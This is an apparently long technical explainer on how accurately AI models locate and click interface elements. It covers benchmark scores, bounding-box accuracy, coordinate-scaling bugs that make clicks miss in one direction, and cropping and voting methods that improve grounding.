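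Mixing runs with and without tools changes the ranking. Mythos Preview's 93.0% with tools is just above GPT-6 Astra's 92.7%, but without tools Mythos Preview is 13 points behind. Mythos Preview with tools also beat its successor, Mythos 5, by 2.3 points, slightly more than chance would explain. Anthropic gives no reason. Mythos 5 may crop the image less often because it finds most targets at first sight, but that is a guess.

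ScreenSpot-Pro scores for newer models are harder to find, partly because laboratories have begun to drop the test. The image section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports four tests, none of them ScreenSpot-Pro. A month earlier, in its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already favoured tests based on realistic professional tasks, on the grounds that they are closer to how customers use the model. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page measures computer use only by whole tasks, on which Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all score above GPT-6 Astra. These three models may well click at least as accurately as GPT-6 Astra, but whole tasks also depend on planning, so click accuracy can't be inferred from these scores.

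The best model scored about 93% in September 2026, according to the laboratories' figures. It is only a plausible guess that GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals do as well or better in December. Accuracy is even less certain for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MAI-UI-8B's 65.8% is ten months old, and larger open models released since then probably score higher.

### How good are the boxes?

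A ScreenSpot-Pro score gives almost no information about how accurately a model locates an element's edges, because scoring uses only the centre of the predicted box. A box twice as wide and twice as high as a button counts as correct if its centre is inside the button.

Evidence on how accurately models place the edges of a box comes mostly from photographs. The older tests are the RefCOCO family, where the model reads a phrase such as "the man in the blue shirt" and draws one box on an everyday photograph. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5. As in screen grounding, each phrase has one target, but the objects are usually large and familiar, so a box can be quite loose and still pass.

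*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) brings together 100 image datasets from many fields. It shows that vision-language models, which do very well on common things such as cars and pedestrians, generalise poorly to objects and kinds of image that are rare in their training data. On difficult medical images, Qwen2.5-VL and GroundingDINO, a detector that takes text descriptions, scored under 2% without any examples to learn from. A few labelled examples help. In a 2025 competition on the same data, where contestants could use a handful of them, the winning team beat the paper's baseline by 17 points of mAP.

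Those models date from early 2025, and the best models have since become much better at drawing boxes. Roboflow, a company that sells tools for building image-recognition systems and took part in that study, now tests dozens of general models on the same set of real-world images. Each model receives a photograph and a list of labels and must return a box for every object that matches a label. One picture contains 50 pills, another 43 banana trees, and a third shows a basketball game with 19 objects under seven labels, including "referee" and "jersey number". The results below are from Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* in October 2026.

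| Model | Reasoning effort | mAP@50 | mAP@75 | mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 85.1% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Low | 84.7% | 67.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Low | 82.5% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 82.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% |

Roboflow's *Gemini 2.5 Pro vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 33.7% on the same measure, against 82.1% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, according to Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 81.6%. The best open-weight model in that ranking, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 65.7%, about the same as the better commercial models a generation earlier. The gap between open and commercial models is still wide for boxes, at nearly 20 points.

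Scores fall when the required IoU rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which shows how loosely the boxes fit. GPT-6 Astra loses 18 points, GPT-6.1 Terra loses 17, and Gemini 4 Argon, at low effort, loses between 11 and 12. For a square object and a box of the right size, an IoU of 0.75 allows an error of about 7% of the side in both directions, or 7 pixels on an object 100 pixels wide. Many of the boxes that count as correct at 0.5 are evidently further off than that. GPT-6.1 Terra beats Gemini 4 Argon at 0.5 but loses to it at 0.75, so the better choice between them depends on whether the task is to locate the pills roughly or to measure them.

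The test may favour Google's Gemini because the prompt requires every model to give its boxes in Gemini's usual convention, with the vertical coordinate first on a scale from 0 to 1000. A model such as Claude has to convert. GPT-6.1 Terra's lead at the lower threshold suggests that converting is only a small handicap for a strong model, but it could explain part of Gemini's advantage in tight edges.

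Models make other errors besides loose edges. Roboflow ran a newer version of the detection test on 27 November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort had a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 71.8%. About one in five of its boxes was wrong, meaning that the box was too loose, had the wrong label, repeated an earlier box or enclosed nothing relevant. The model also left more than a quarter of the real objects without a matching box. Roboflow doesn't break the wrong boxes down by cause, so the number of duplicates is unknown.

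With high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra found more of the objects, but its boxes were no more reliable. Recall rose to 78.7%, while precision fell two points to 78.3%. The overall score rose from 65.0% to 70.3%, the price per image from 9 to 65 cents, and the time from 26 seconds to five minutes. These are single runs, so the fall in precision may be noise, but the gain in recall is several times larger and probably real.

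Models could do better or worse on screens than these results suggest. Controls have straight edges and sharp corners, so their boundaries are clearer than those of a banana tree seen from above. But controls are also small, and IoU falls quickly on small objects, as in the example of the 16-pixel icon. A button also has two possible boundaries, the visible outline and the region that responds to a click, which often includes blank space around the label. A model can choose the wrong one and still click correctly.

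The closest evidence on interface elements comes from text, since most controls carry some. Some questions in Roboflow's reading test require the model to transcribe a piece of text and draw a box around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.5% on these at low effort and 95.9% on plain transcription. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the located text must match exactly, while plain transcription earns partial credit despite small errors. Still, the result fits with the loose box edges on photographs, and suggests that a model can read a label almost perfectly but locate its edges less accurately. The test images are not screenshots, and the crisp type on a screen should be easier.

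### Against dedicated object detectors

An object detector is a neural network that only finds objects in images. It computes the four edges of each box directly as numbers, along with a label and a confidence score, rather than writing numerals one token at a time. Developers train it on labelled images of the objects it should find. RF-DETR and YOLO26 are two current families of detectors.

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Roboflow reports an mAP@50:95 of 48.4 to 59.9 for RF-DETR and 39.9 to 56.3 for YOLO26, depending on the size of the network. GPT-6.1 Terra's 63.6% on Roboflow's own test is higher, but it can't be compared with these scores because the images and labels are different. COCO's pictures are often crowded, with many small and half-hidden objects, and the choice of pictures alone can move an mAP by tens of points.

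Average precision also works differently for the two kinds of model because it ranks boxes by confidence. A detector gives each box a confidence score, so its doubtful guesses rank last and do little harm. Roboflow prompts language models for only boxes and labels, so a doubtful box counts as much as a certain one. This makes a language model's score a little lower than it could be if the model reported its confidence, which is a reason to look at precision and recall separately.

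Roboflow recommends a trained detector for precise boxes around a fixed set of objects, and a language model when the user wants to describe any object in plain words. Roboflow makes the detector RF-DETR, so it has an interest in the first recommendation, but speed and price support it. In October, GPT-6 Astra at low effort took 11 seconds and cost 5 cents per image, and the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra took 14 seconds. Detectors like RF-DETR can process video in real time.

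A detector trained on interfaces can put a box around every button on a page, and OmniParser-v2 was used this way to check Zhao and colleagues' labels. But it can't tell which of those buttons carries out "share this file with the design team". A vision-language model can, and although its boxes are looser, that matters little for a click. Developers sometimes combine the two, as in set-of-mark prompting, where a detector proposes the boxes and a language model chooses among them. This fails if the detector misses the right element.

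### What a score of 93% leaves out

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can locate an element in a screenshot. It leaves out planning and carrying out tasks because of legal concerns over the licences of the professional programs. The model sees one still image and answers once. It cannot hover over an unfamiliar icon to read its tooltip, open a menu, scroll, or notice that a click had no effect and try again, as people do in software they don't know well. This makes the test harder than real use for a model that can recover from a miss, though easier in that the screen never changes between the screenshot and the click.

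The screens are harder than usual in other ways. Few people use a high-resolution monitor with display scaling turned off, and most clicks happen in browsers and on phones, where buttons are larger. A model that hits 93% of the targets here should do better on an ordinary shopping site. ScreenSpot-v2, on which a small model reaches almost 96%, is closer to ordinary use.

ScreenSpot-Pro's instructions, however, are easier than those an agent faces. An expert wrote each one while looking at the target, and reviewers made sure that exactly one element fits. An agent's instructions come from its own plan, which may call for a button that is not on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro has no such cases, so a model that always clicks something loses no points for it. OSWorld-G includes them, so it is a useful second test for anyone choosing a model for unattended work.

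Accuracy also varies by type of target and software, which a single average doesn't show. In 2025 OS-Atlas-7B hit 28.1% of the targets with text but only 4.0% of the icons, and its accuracy was nearly three times as high in office programs as in engineering design software. Li and colleagues suggest that the meanings of professional icons seldom appear in web data, and that the makers of such programs assume users already know them. The laboratories' 2026 figures don't include this breakdown. About 590 of the targets are icons, so if all of GPT-6 Astra's 115 misses were on icons, its accuracy would be about 80% on icons and 100% on text. The actual split is presumably somewhere between that extreme and equal accuracy on both.

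Accuracy can also depend on the language of the instructions. Li and colleagues translated every instruction into Chinese with GPT-4 and checked the translations themselves. With the Chinese instructions, OS-Atlas-7B fell only from 18.9% to 16.8%, but UGround fell from 16.5% to 7.7%. Today's large models are much better at Chinese, so the loss is probably smaller now. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish only one number per model, so readers can't check this from their reports. The test has no instructions in languages with less training data than Chinese.

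The test set is also public. Li and colleagues released the images, instructions and answers so that others could run the test, so copies can end up in training data. Nothing indicates that a laboratory has deliberately trained on them. Even without training on the test, developers who compare versions of a model on ScreenSpot-Pro and keep the best one will gradually fit their choices to it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used it to measure the gains from several of their design decisions. The screenshots also show Photoshop 2020, SolidWorks 2018 and other versions that were already old when the test appeared, and a model may have seen many pictures of those interfaces in tutorials. Testing on redesigned programs would be fairer, and a private test set would be fairer still.

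Errors in the labels matter more as scores rise. A few wrong boxes made little difference when OS-Atlas-7B missed 1,280 targets. If 1% of the labels are wrong, that is 16 instructions, equal to one in seven of GPT-6 Astra's misses. Two reviewers per example should have caught most mistakes, but the original ScreenSpot needed a corrected edition within a year. In May 2026 Anthropic said another test, of chart reading, was close to its ceiling with its best model at 92.5%, because some of the official answers were wrong and some questions had no answer. No one has published a similar audit of ScreenSpot-Pro, so a rise from 93% to 95% could mean better clicking or a closer fit to the annotators' mistakes.

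## Why do clicks sometimes all miss in the same direction?

If every click lands too far up and to the left, the model has probably found the right elements, but the program that moves the mouse is using its coordinates incorrectly. Coordinates refer to an image of a particular size and origin, called a coordinate frame. The model's coordinates are for the image it processed, while the mouse uses screen coordinates. If the image and screen differ in size and the program doesn't convert between them correctly, clicks miss in a consistent pattern, however accurate the model is. In May 2026, Anthropic called this the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

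### One screenshot, four clicks

Anthropic's models before Claude 4.7 accept images of up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and up to 1,568 visual tokens, with one token for each 28 by 28 pixel square. When an image exceeds either limit, Anthropic's API shrinks it to the largest size that satisfies both, keeping its proportions.

The API shrinks a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819, which uses 1,560 tokens. A developer who knows only the limit on the longer side would expect 1568 by 882, but an image that size would use 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, more than the API allows. Anthropic warns developers about this case. The API then adds blank pixels along the bottom to bring the height up to 840, because it needs to be a multiple of 28, as the width already is.

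Each coordinate in the shrunken image is 1456/1920, or about 0.758, of its value on the screen. For a target at (1500, 900) on the screen, a perfectly accurate model returns (1137.5, 682.5). Where the click lands then depends on how the program uses those coordinates.

| What the program does with (1137.5, 682.5) | Where the click lands | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies both numbers by 1920/1456 | (1500, 900) | None |
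| Uses them unchanged | (1137.5, 682.5) | 362 pixels left, 217 up |
| Rescales as if the image were 1568 by 882 | (1393, 836) | 107 left, 64 up |
| Divides the height by the padded 840 instead of 819 | (1500, 877.5) | 22 up |

Even the smallest of these errors is enough to miss a button 40 pixels high.

The misses share a direction because they all come from one wrong multiplication. Let s be the width of the processed image divided by the width of the screen, and k the factor by which the program multiplies the model's answer. A target at distance x from the left edge then receives a click at ksx, so

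miss = (ks − 1)x,

and the same holds for the height. When ks is 1 the click is right. When it is below 1, every click falls short, toward the top left corner, and when it is above 1, every click overshoots toward the bottom right. The miss is proportional to the distance from the corner, and at the corner itself it is zero.

With unscaled coordinates on the 1920 by 1080 screen, each click falls 24% short of its target, measured from the top-left corner. The click still lands on a 120 by 40 pixel button if the button's centre is within about 248 pixels of the left edge and 82 pixels of the top. The browser's back button and a program's File menu may therefore work while clicks on almost everything else miss, so the fault is easy to overlook in a quick test.

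Small mismatches are harder to recognise. According to Anthropic, the most common cause of misaligned coordinates is that developers overlook the token limit, which can cause an image to be shrunk even when neither side is over 1,568 pixels. For example, a 1440 by 900 screenshot needs 52 × 33 = 1,716 tokens, so by Anthropic's published code the older models receive it at 1389 by 868. If the program doesn't correct for the resizing, a click meant for (1200, 700) lands 42 pixels too far left and 25 too high. A developer could mistake this for slight inaccuracy in the model and spend a long time rewording prompts before checking the arithmetic.

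### Other ways to get the frame wrong

High-density screens, such as Apple's Retina displays, draw each logical pixel with two physical pixels in each direction. The mouse moves in logical pixels, but screenshots on a Mac often record physical ones. If the logical screen is 1280 by 800, the screenshot is 2560 by 1600, and the centre of the Submit button from the earlier example, (620, 630), appears at (1240, 1260). A program that doesn't halve these numbers clicks 460 pixels below the bottom of the screen. With an older Claude model, the API shrinks the same screenshot to 1389 by 868, close to the logical size. If the program ignores this scaling too, the two errors nearly cancel, and the click lands at about (673, 684), 34 pixels below the button's lower edge.

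Clicks can also miss in one direction when a program changes a screenshot's proportions and then scales both coordinates back by the same ratio. If it resizes a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1024 by 768, the width shrinks to 53% and the height to 71%. A target at (1500, 900) moves to (800, 640). Multiplying both coordinates by the horizontal ratio, 1920/1024, gives (1500, 1200), which is off the screen. Using a separate ratio for each direction corrects the click, but the image the model receives is still distorted, and Anthropic lists that distortion as a cause of near misses.

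A program can also mistake a 0 to 1000 scale for pixels, as in the earlier Submit button example. On the 1920 by 1080 screen, (1500, 900) becomes (781, 833), so the click lands 719 pixels too far left but only 67 too high. Because the scale stretches width and height differently, the clicks don't shift straight toward the top-left corner, and on a screen less than 1000 pixels high they land too low as well as too far left. Google's guide to computer use with Gemini makes this mistake easy, because it describes the model's predictions as "pixel coordinates scaled to the height and width of the screen" and only further down tells developers to convert from a 1000 by 1000 grid.

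Swapping x and y produces a different pattern. Gemini returns clicks as separate values named x and y, which leaves little room for this mistake, but it returns bounding boxes as plain lists with the vertical coordinate first. A program that asks for a box, reads it as x first and clicks its centre would click at (1009, 387) for the Submit button instead of (620, 630). The swap reflects every point across the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right of the screen, so clicks meant for the top right land in the bottom left and vice versa, while clicks meant for targets near the diagonal hardly move.

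Clicks all miss by the same distance in the same direction when their coordinates are measured from the wrong origin. Claude's computer use tool can zoom in on part of the screen, but Anthropic specifies that Claude still gives coordinates relative to the full screenshot. If a developer assumes they are relative to the zoomed region and adds that region's position, every click after a zoom shifts by that amount. Clicks also shift by a constant amount when the screenshot shows only a web page but the mouse uses coordinates measured from the corner of the whole desktop.

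### The providers' rules, and what changes with the model

The table shows the coordinates a perfectly accurate model in each family should return for a target at (1500, 900) on a 1920 by 1080 screen. The Claude rows follow Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to the models, and the GPT-6 Astra rows follow OpenAI's equivalent guide. The Qwen rows come from the developers' descriptions of two 2025 models, and newer Qwen models may differ.

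| Model | Size of the image the model processes | Coordinates returned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1456 by 819 | (1137.5, 682.5) |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 by 1080 | (1500, 900) |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 1920 by 1080 | (1500, 900) |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 by 288 | (400, 240) |
| Gemini | Any | (781, 833), on a 0 to 1000 scale |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1932 by 1092 | (1509, 910) |
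| Qwen3-VL | Any | (781, 833), on a 0 to 1000 scale |

Gemini gives coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000, as fractions of the image's width and height. Shrinking the image doesn't change these fractions, so resizing on the provider's servers cannot shift Gemini's clicks. To convert the coordinates to pixels, the program only needs to know the size of the window it is clicking in.

A program that clicks by pixel coordinates can break when the model changes. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the limit on an image's longer side to 2,576 pixels, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot stays at full size. If a developer moves from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and the program still multiplies coordinates by 1920/1456, a click meant for (1500, 900) goes to (1978, 1187), outside the screen. These misses are in the opposite direction from those in the original example.

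A default setting can cause a similar problem with OpenAI's models. The "detail" parameter controls how far the API may shrink an image, and its default depends on the model. Under OpenAI's rules, a 3840 by 2160 screenshot sent without this parameter shrinks to 2048 by 1152 for GPT-5.4 but stays at full size for GPT-5.5. For computer use, OpenAI advises developers to set the parameter to "original" rather than "high" or "low". A developer who shrinks screenshots to save money has to convert the coordinates back to the original size. OpenAI reports strong results at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900, but both sizes exceed the token limit of the older Claude models, so a program that uses either size and then switches to one of those models gets mismatched coordinates.

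Older versions of Anthropic's computer use tool had the developer declare the display's width and height, and if those dimensions didn't match the image, every click shifted. The version dated August 2026 doesn't accept these dimensions, and the API rejects a screenshot over the size limits instead of silently shrinking it. The developer's program now has to shrink large screenshots and convert the click coordinates itself.

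### Finding the fault

Anthropic publishes a table of symptoms for developers whose clicks miss. Its main entries are these.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks are off in one consistent direction | The program applies the screenshot's coordinates to a display of another size | Scale by the ratio of screen to screenshot, and allow for doubled pixels on a Mac |
| Clicks land in the right area but miss | The target is tiny, shrinking has lost detail, or the proportions are distorted | Let the model zoom in, capture at a lower pixel density or crop, and keep the proportions |
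| Clicks land on the wrong element | The instruction is ambiguous, or similar elements are nearby | Describe the element's position and use smaller steps |
| Accuracy is poor everywhere | The resolution is too low | Try 1280 by 720 |

The table is a good starting point, but its first two symptoms can overlap. In the 1440 by 900 example, an error of about 3.5% puts clicks in the right area but just off the target. A developer following the second row would turn on zooming, which doesn't fix a wrong conversion. An earlier version of the table, from May 2026, also listed putting the screenshot before the instruction in the prompt as a cause of a consistent offset. The current version omits that cause, and Anthropic now recommends putting the instruction first only to improve accuracy in general.

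The size of the miss at different places on the screen is a more reliable clue. A developer can ask the model to click four or five elements whose true positions are known, some near the top left corner and some far from it, and compare the answers with the truth. A reply in an OpenAI developer forum thread, *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, suggests the same approach of sampling known points and working out the transformation. For the horizontal direction, it amounts to fitting a line,

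x clicked = a × x true + b.

If a differs from 1 and b is about zero, the program is using the wrong scale, and the value of a often identifies the cause. A value of 0.758 on a 1920-pixel screen means that the coordinates were never scaled back up after the screenshot was shrunk to 1456 pixels, and a value of 2 means a Retina screen. If a is 1 and b is not zero, the origin is wrong. If the clicked x follows the true y instead of the true x, the program has swapped the axes. If the misses scatter in all directions without growing toward the bottom right, the coordinate frame is probably fine and the model is imprecise.

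Drawing the model's predicted click on an image is an even faster way to tell whether the model or the coordinate conversion is at fault. Anthropic recommends logging predicted clicks and overlaying them on the screenshots. If the unconverted point hits the target on the image as the model processed it, the model was right and the conversion is at fault. Drawing that point on the original full-size screenshot instead would make a correct answer look wrong.

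Anthropic's sample code checks that clicks fall within the screen. This catches clicks that overshoot the screen's edge, as they often do, but never clicks that fall short, because multiplying a valid position by less than 1 gives another valid position. The check would catch many of the Retina errors but none of the errors from an unscaled 1456 by 819 image.

### Preventing it

The safest arrangement is for the screenshot the model sees and the display it clicks on to share one coordinate frame. Many agents run on a virtual display, so the developer can choose a size that allows this. At 1280 by 720, which Anthropic recommended as a starting point for its older models, the screenshot is within every provider's limits at full detail, and pixel coordinates from Claude or GPT-6 Astra need no conversion.

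If the screen has to be larger, the program should shrink the screenshot before sending it and remember the factor. The choice of resizing algorithm made no difference in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's computer use guide has a short function that shrinks a screenshot to about 1.15 million pixels, which for 1920 by 1080 means 1429 by 804. That is safely within the limits, so the API doesn't resize the image again and the remembered factor is right. But if a program sends the full screenshot and uses this function afterwards to estimate the size the API chose, a click meant for (1500, 900) lands about 27 pixels too far right and 16 too low. A longer function in Anthropic's guide to coordinates calculates the exact size by counting tokens. It needs the limits of the model in use, because using the limits for the wrong group of models shifts every click.

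A correct program can still break later if someone plugs in a bigger monitor or switches models. To catch this, developers using Anthropic's API can mark an image with the setting `"oversized_image": "error"`. The API then rejects the image if it is too large, instead of shrinking it, and reports the largest size that fits. A rejected request is much easier to notice than an agent that clicks 362 pixels too far to the left. For the 1920 by 1080 screenshot and an older Claude model, the largest size is 1456 by 819. When a request lists several models, such as a main one and a fallback, the image must fit all of them. The setting is off by default and applies to each image separately. It doesn't work for PDF pages, which the API converts to images at sizes the developer can't control.

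OpenAI's API also has a hard limit, but a much higher one. It rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 3840 by 2160 screenshot needs far fewer. OpenAI's introductory example for computer use has a different safeguard. Before clicking, the program gets the rectangle of the one control the model may use from the browser and rejects any click outside it, so a frame mismatch stops the program with an error. This check requires knowing the permitted controls in advance and having access to the page, so it suits automated tests better than open-ended agents.

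### How a mismatch corrupts benchmark scores

The same mistake can ruin a measurement of the model. If an evaluator sends a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, the API shrinks the image to 1456 by 819, and a target in the middle of the screen comes back as (728, 409.5). Compared with the original position, (1920, 1080), without conversion, that answer is 1,192 pixels too far left and about 670 too high. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target would be a square about 76 pixels wide on such a screen, and an unconverted answer would hit it only if the target's centre were within about 60 pixels of both the left and top edges, so even a model that located every element perfectly would score close to zero.

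Jahin and Parvez (2026) ran into this problem while testing 19 models for *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, a benchmark of spatial instructions such as "left of" and "inside". When they first ran GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, it returned points like (662, 541) for a target near (1940, 1600) in a 3840 by 2160 image. They changed their code to shrink every image to at most 1,500 pixels on the longer side and convert the answers back to the original scale. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers needed this conversion, as did about 1,500 of GPT-5's. Sonnet's other 284 requests had originally failed because the image files were over 5 megabytes, so none of its original results could be trusted. On their own benchmark, which is mostly synthetic screens, only 219 of Sonnet's 994 answers needed converting.

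The paper's fix may be incomplete. At 1,500 pixels wide, a widescreen image is 844 pixels high and needs 54 × 31 = 1,674 tokens, still over the limit for Sonnet 4.6. Under Anthropic's rule, the API would shrink it again to 1,456 × 819, leaving an error of about 3%. That is 88 pixels for a target 3,000 pixels from the left edge of the original screenshot, enough to miss an average target. Sonnet's score in the paper could therefore be too low, and so could some of the older Claude models' results on spatial instructions.

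It is also unclear which image size GPT-5's coordinates refer to. Jahin and Parvez concluded that OpenAI shrinks images to about 1,024 pixels on the longer side, but OpenAI's published rule for GPT-5 would shrink a 3840 by 2160 image to 1365 by 768. Scaling the point (662, 541) up from that size gives (1862, 1522), which is within the target's width and 64 pixels above it. Scaling it up from 1,024 pixels puts it about 370 pixels to the right of the target and 410 below it. The published rule fits much better, and it would also shrink their 1,500-pixel images by about 9%. But when they checked for this by sending GPT-5 images they had already shrunk, they reported a remaining scale factor of about 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with the rule.

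Labs that test their own models know how their software resizes images. Anthropic, for example, shrinks ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots itself before testing. The risk is greater when outsiders test commercial models, especially when they compare them with open models, whose resizing they can control and inspect. Jahin and Parvez recommend that papers state whether their code accounts for resizing on the provider's side. Without that statement, a very low score for a commercial model on large screenshots is weak evidence that the model can't click.

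## Why are small targets on large screens missed, and does zooming help?

Correct scaling sends a click where the model meant it to go, but it can't restore detail that a screenshot lost when it shrank. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 display. If the program shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, the checkbox becomes

16 × 1280/3840 ≈ 5.3 pixels

wide. The checkbox then takes up about a fifth of the width of one of Claude's 28-pixel visual tokens, and less than 4% of its area. The token has to describe the checkbox along with everything around it. Each pixel of the small image also blends about nine pixels of the original, so a border one pixel thick keeps only about a third of its contrast.

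The model also has less room for error, because its point must land within 2.7 pixels of the checkbox's centre both horizontally and vertically.

### How accuracy falls with size

Li and colleagues found that four models from 2024 (SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround and Qwen2-VL) all became less accurate on ScreenSpot-v2 as the target covered a smaller share of the image.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, measured the effect in visual tokens instead. They count how many tokens the target spans along its shorter side, in the image the model receives:

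span = s × k / p,

where s is the length of that side on the original screen, k is the factor by which the program enlarged or shrank the image, and p is the width of one token in pixels. For the shrunken checkbox, the span is 16 × 1/3 ÷ 28, or 0.19. The table combines nine runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose tokens cover 32 by 32 pixels. Some runs used whole screens and others used crops, and the figures include only images that contained the target.

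| Span of the target, in tokens | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro | Accuracy on three benchmarks together |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 55.4% | 61.2% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 63.1% | 73.7% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 66.9% | 78.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 75.4% | 89.3% |
| 3 to 4 | 86.6% | 92.8% |

For targets that span more than four tokens, the combined accuracy stays between 93% and 98%. The combined column exaggerates the effect of size, because most of the smallest targets come from ScreenSpot-Pro and almost all of the largest come from the easier ScreenSpot-v2. But accuracy also rises steeply with target size within ScreenSpot-Pro alone. The median target there is 24 pixels on its shorter side, so even at full size it spans only three quarters of a token.

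Enlarging the whole screenshot barely improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tried it on ScreenSpot-Pro, the median target became 1.7 times as wide and tall, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, well within chance, and the model used 2.2 times as many visual tokens. The model had already received most screenshots at close to full size, so enlarging them added no detail and left it with the whole screen to search. Cropping the screenshot around the model's first answer, without enlargement, raised accuracy by 8.1 points. Magnifying the crop to twice its width and height added another 2.6 points.

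*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) kept each screenshot at its original size and placed one or three unrelated screenshots beside it. Most of the models tested became less accurate, although the target had lost no detail. A large screen therefore lowers accuracy by itself, because it gives the model more places to click.

### What a 28-pixel border revealed

Predicted locations on large screens are also unstable. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MVP*, ran GTA1-7B, an open model trained for clicking, on ScreenSpot-Pro twice, once with the original screenshots and once with a 28-pixel border added. The border covers nothing and leaves the target the same size, but the two predictions were 193 pixels apart on average, several times the width of a typical target. The distance was greater on high-resolution screens and for small targets.

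The model hit 49.8% of the targets on the original screenshots. Adding the border changed 7.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. But for 57.5% of the targets, at least one of the two predictions, with or without the border, was right.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is able to find many of the targets it misses when it looks at the full screen only once. The 57.5% alone is weak evidence for this, because it assumes that someone who knows the answer picks the better of two tries. Scored this way, two tries always do at least as well as one, even if the model is guessing between two similar icons. A rule that beat a single look by choosing among several predictions without knowing the answer would be much better evidence.

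Their method, Multi-View Prediction (MVP), is a rule of this kind:

1. The model answers once from the full screenshot. The program records how strongly the comma between the two coordinates draws on each visual token, and keeps the top 100 tokens.
2. The program cuts out a 1280 by 720 region around each of these tokens. It keeps the regions that contain the most top tokens, four of them for GTA1-7B and two for Qwen3-VL.
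3. The program doubles the width and height of each region, and the model answers again from each one.
4. The program converts all the answers to full-screen coordinates, groups points that lie within 14 pixels of each other, and clicks the centre of the largest group.

The method relies on wrong predictions scattering over the screen while right ones fall inside the same small box. It raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7%. Choosing one of the predictions at random gave 55.7%. Averaging them gave 46.6%, below the original 49.8%, because the midpoint between a right prediction and a wrong one usually lies on neither element.

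Some of the improvement comes from the crops and some from the voting. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues also voted among the model's predictions on copies of the full screenshot that differed only in their borders. Voting alone raised the score by 7.5 points to 57.3% without changing the model or giving it new information, which is good evidence that the model could already locate some of the targets it had missed. Replacing the bordered copies with crops raised the score to 59.1%, and enlarging the crops raised it to 61.7%.

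Voting still fails to select many correct predictions. With four views, at least one prediction was right for 70.2% of targets, 8.5 points more than voting achieved. With ten views, this figure rose to 73.0%, but voting did slightly worse than with four. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to pick the best candidate, but it did no better than voting overall.

Voting also needs different views of the screenshot. Liu and colleagues drew eight answers from the same unaltered screenshot, with some randomness in the model's choice of digits. At least one of the eight was right 5 to 11 percentage points more often than a single answer, depending on the model. But choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When the single answer was wrong, often only one or two of the eight were right, so voting produced the same mistake.

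Wang and colleagues reproduced MVP's gain by running the official code with Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Both the single look and MVP scored about 3.5 points below the published figures, but MVP's gain over the single look was 10.4 points, compared with 10.3 in the original paper. MVP needs access to the model's internal attention, so it works with open models but not with commercial models available only through an API.

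### Cropping and trying again

Other methods need only the model's answers. The simplest, which Li and colleagues call ReGround, crops a square around the model's first answer and asks the same question again. With one extra call and a crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels, it raised OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 40.2%. A crop of 512 by 512 raised it to only 25.1%, because a small crop loses context the model needs.

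The same team's more elaborate method, ScreenSeekeR, adds a second model, GPT-4o, as a planner. GPT-4o hit under 1% of the targets by itself, but it has learned how software is usually laid out. It uses the instruction and the screenshot to name areas likely to contain the target and elements likely to be next to it. For example, a "new" button is usually near a "delete" button. OS-Atlas then locates these areas and elements, and the program turns the resulting boxes into candidate areas.

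To decide which area to search first, the program gives each one points for every located box whose centre falls inside it:

points = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.3²)),

where d is the distance from the middle of the area, measured as a fraction of the area's width and height. A box in the very middle adds 1 point, and a box at the midpoint of an edge adds about 0.25. This stops a huge area from winning just because it contains everything. The program crops the best area and repeats the whole process inside it. When a crop is small enough, OS-Atlas gives the target's position and GPT-4o checks it. If GPT-4o rejects the answer, the search moves on to the next area.

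ScreenSeekeR reached 48.1%. ReGround, which has no planner, achieved about three quarters of that gain. When ScreenSeekeR searched only once, its score fell to 41.9%, so most of the planner's benefit comes from repeated searching. The full method found 64.1% of the targets with text but only 22.4% of the icons, up from 4.0%.

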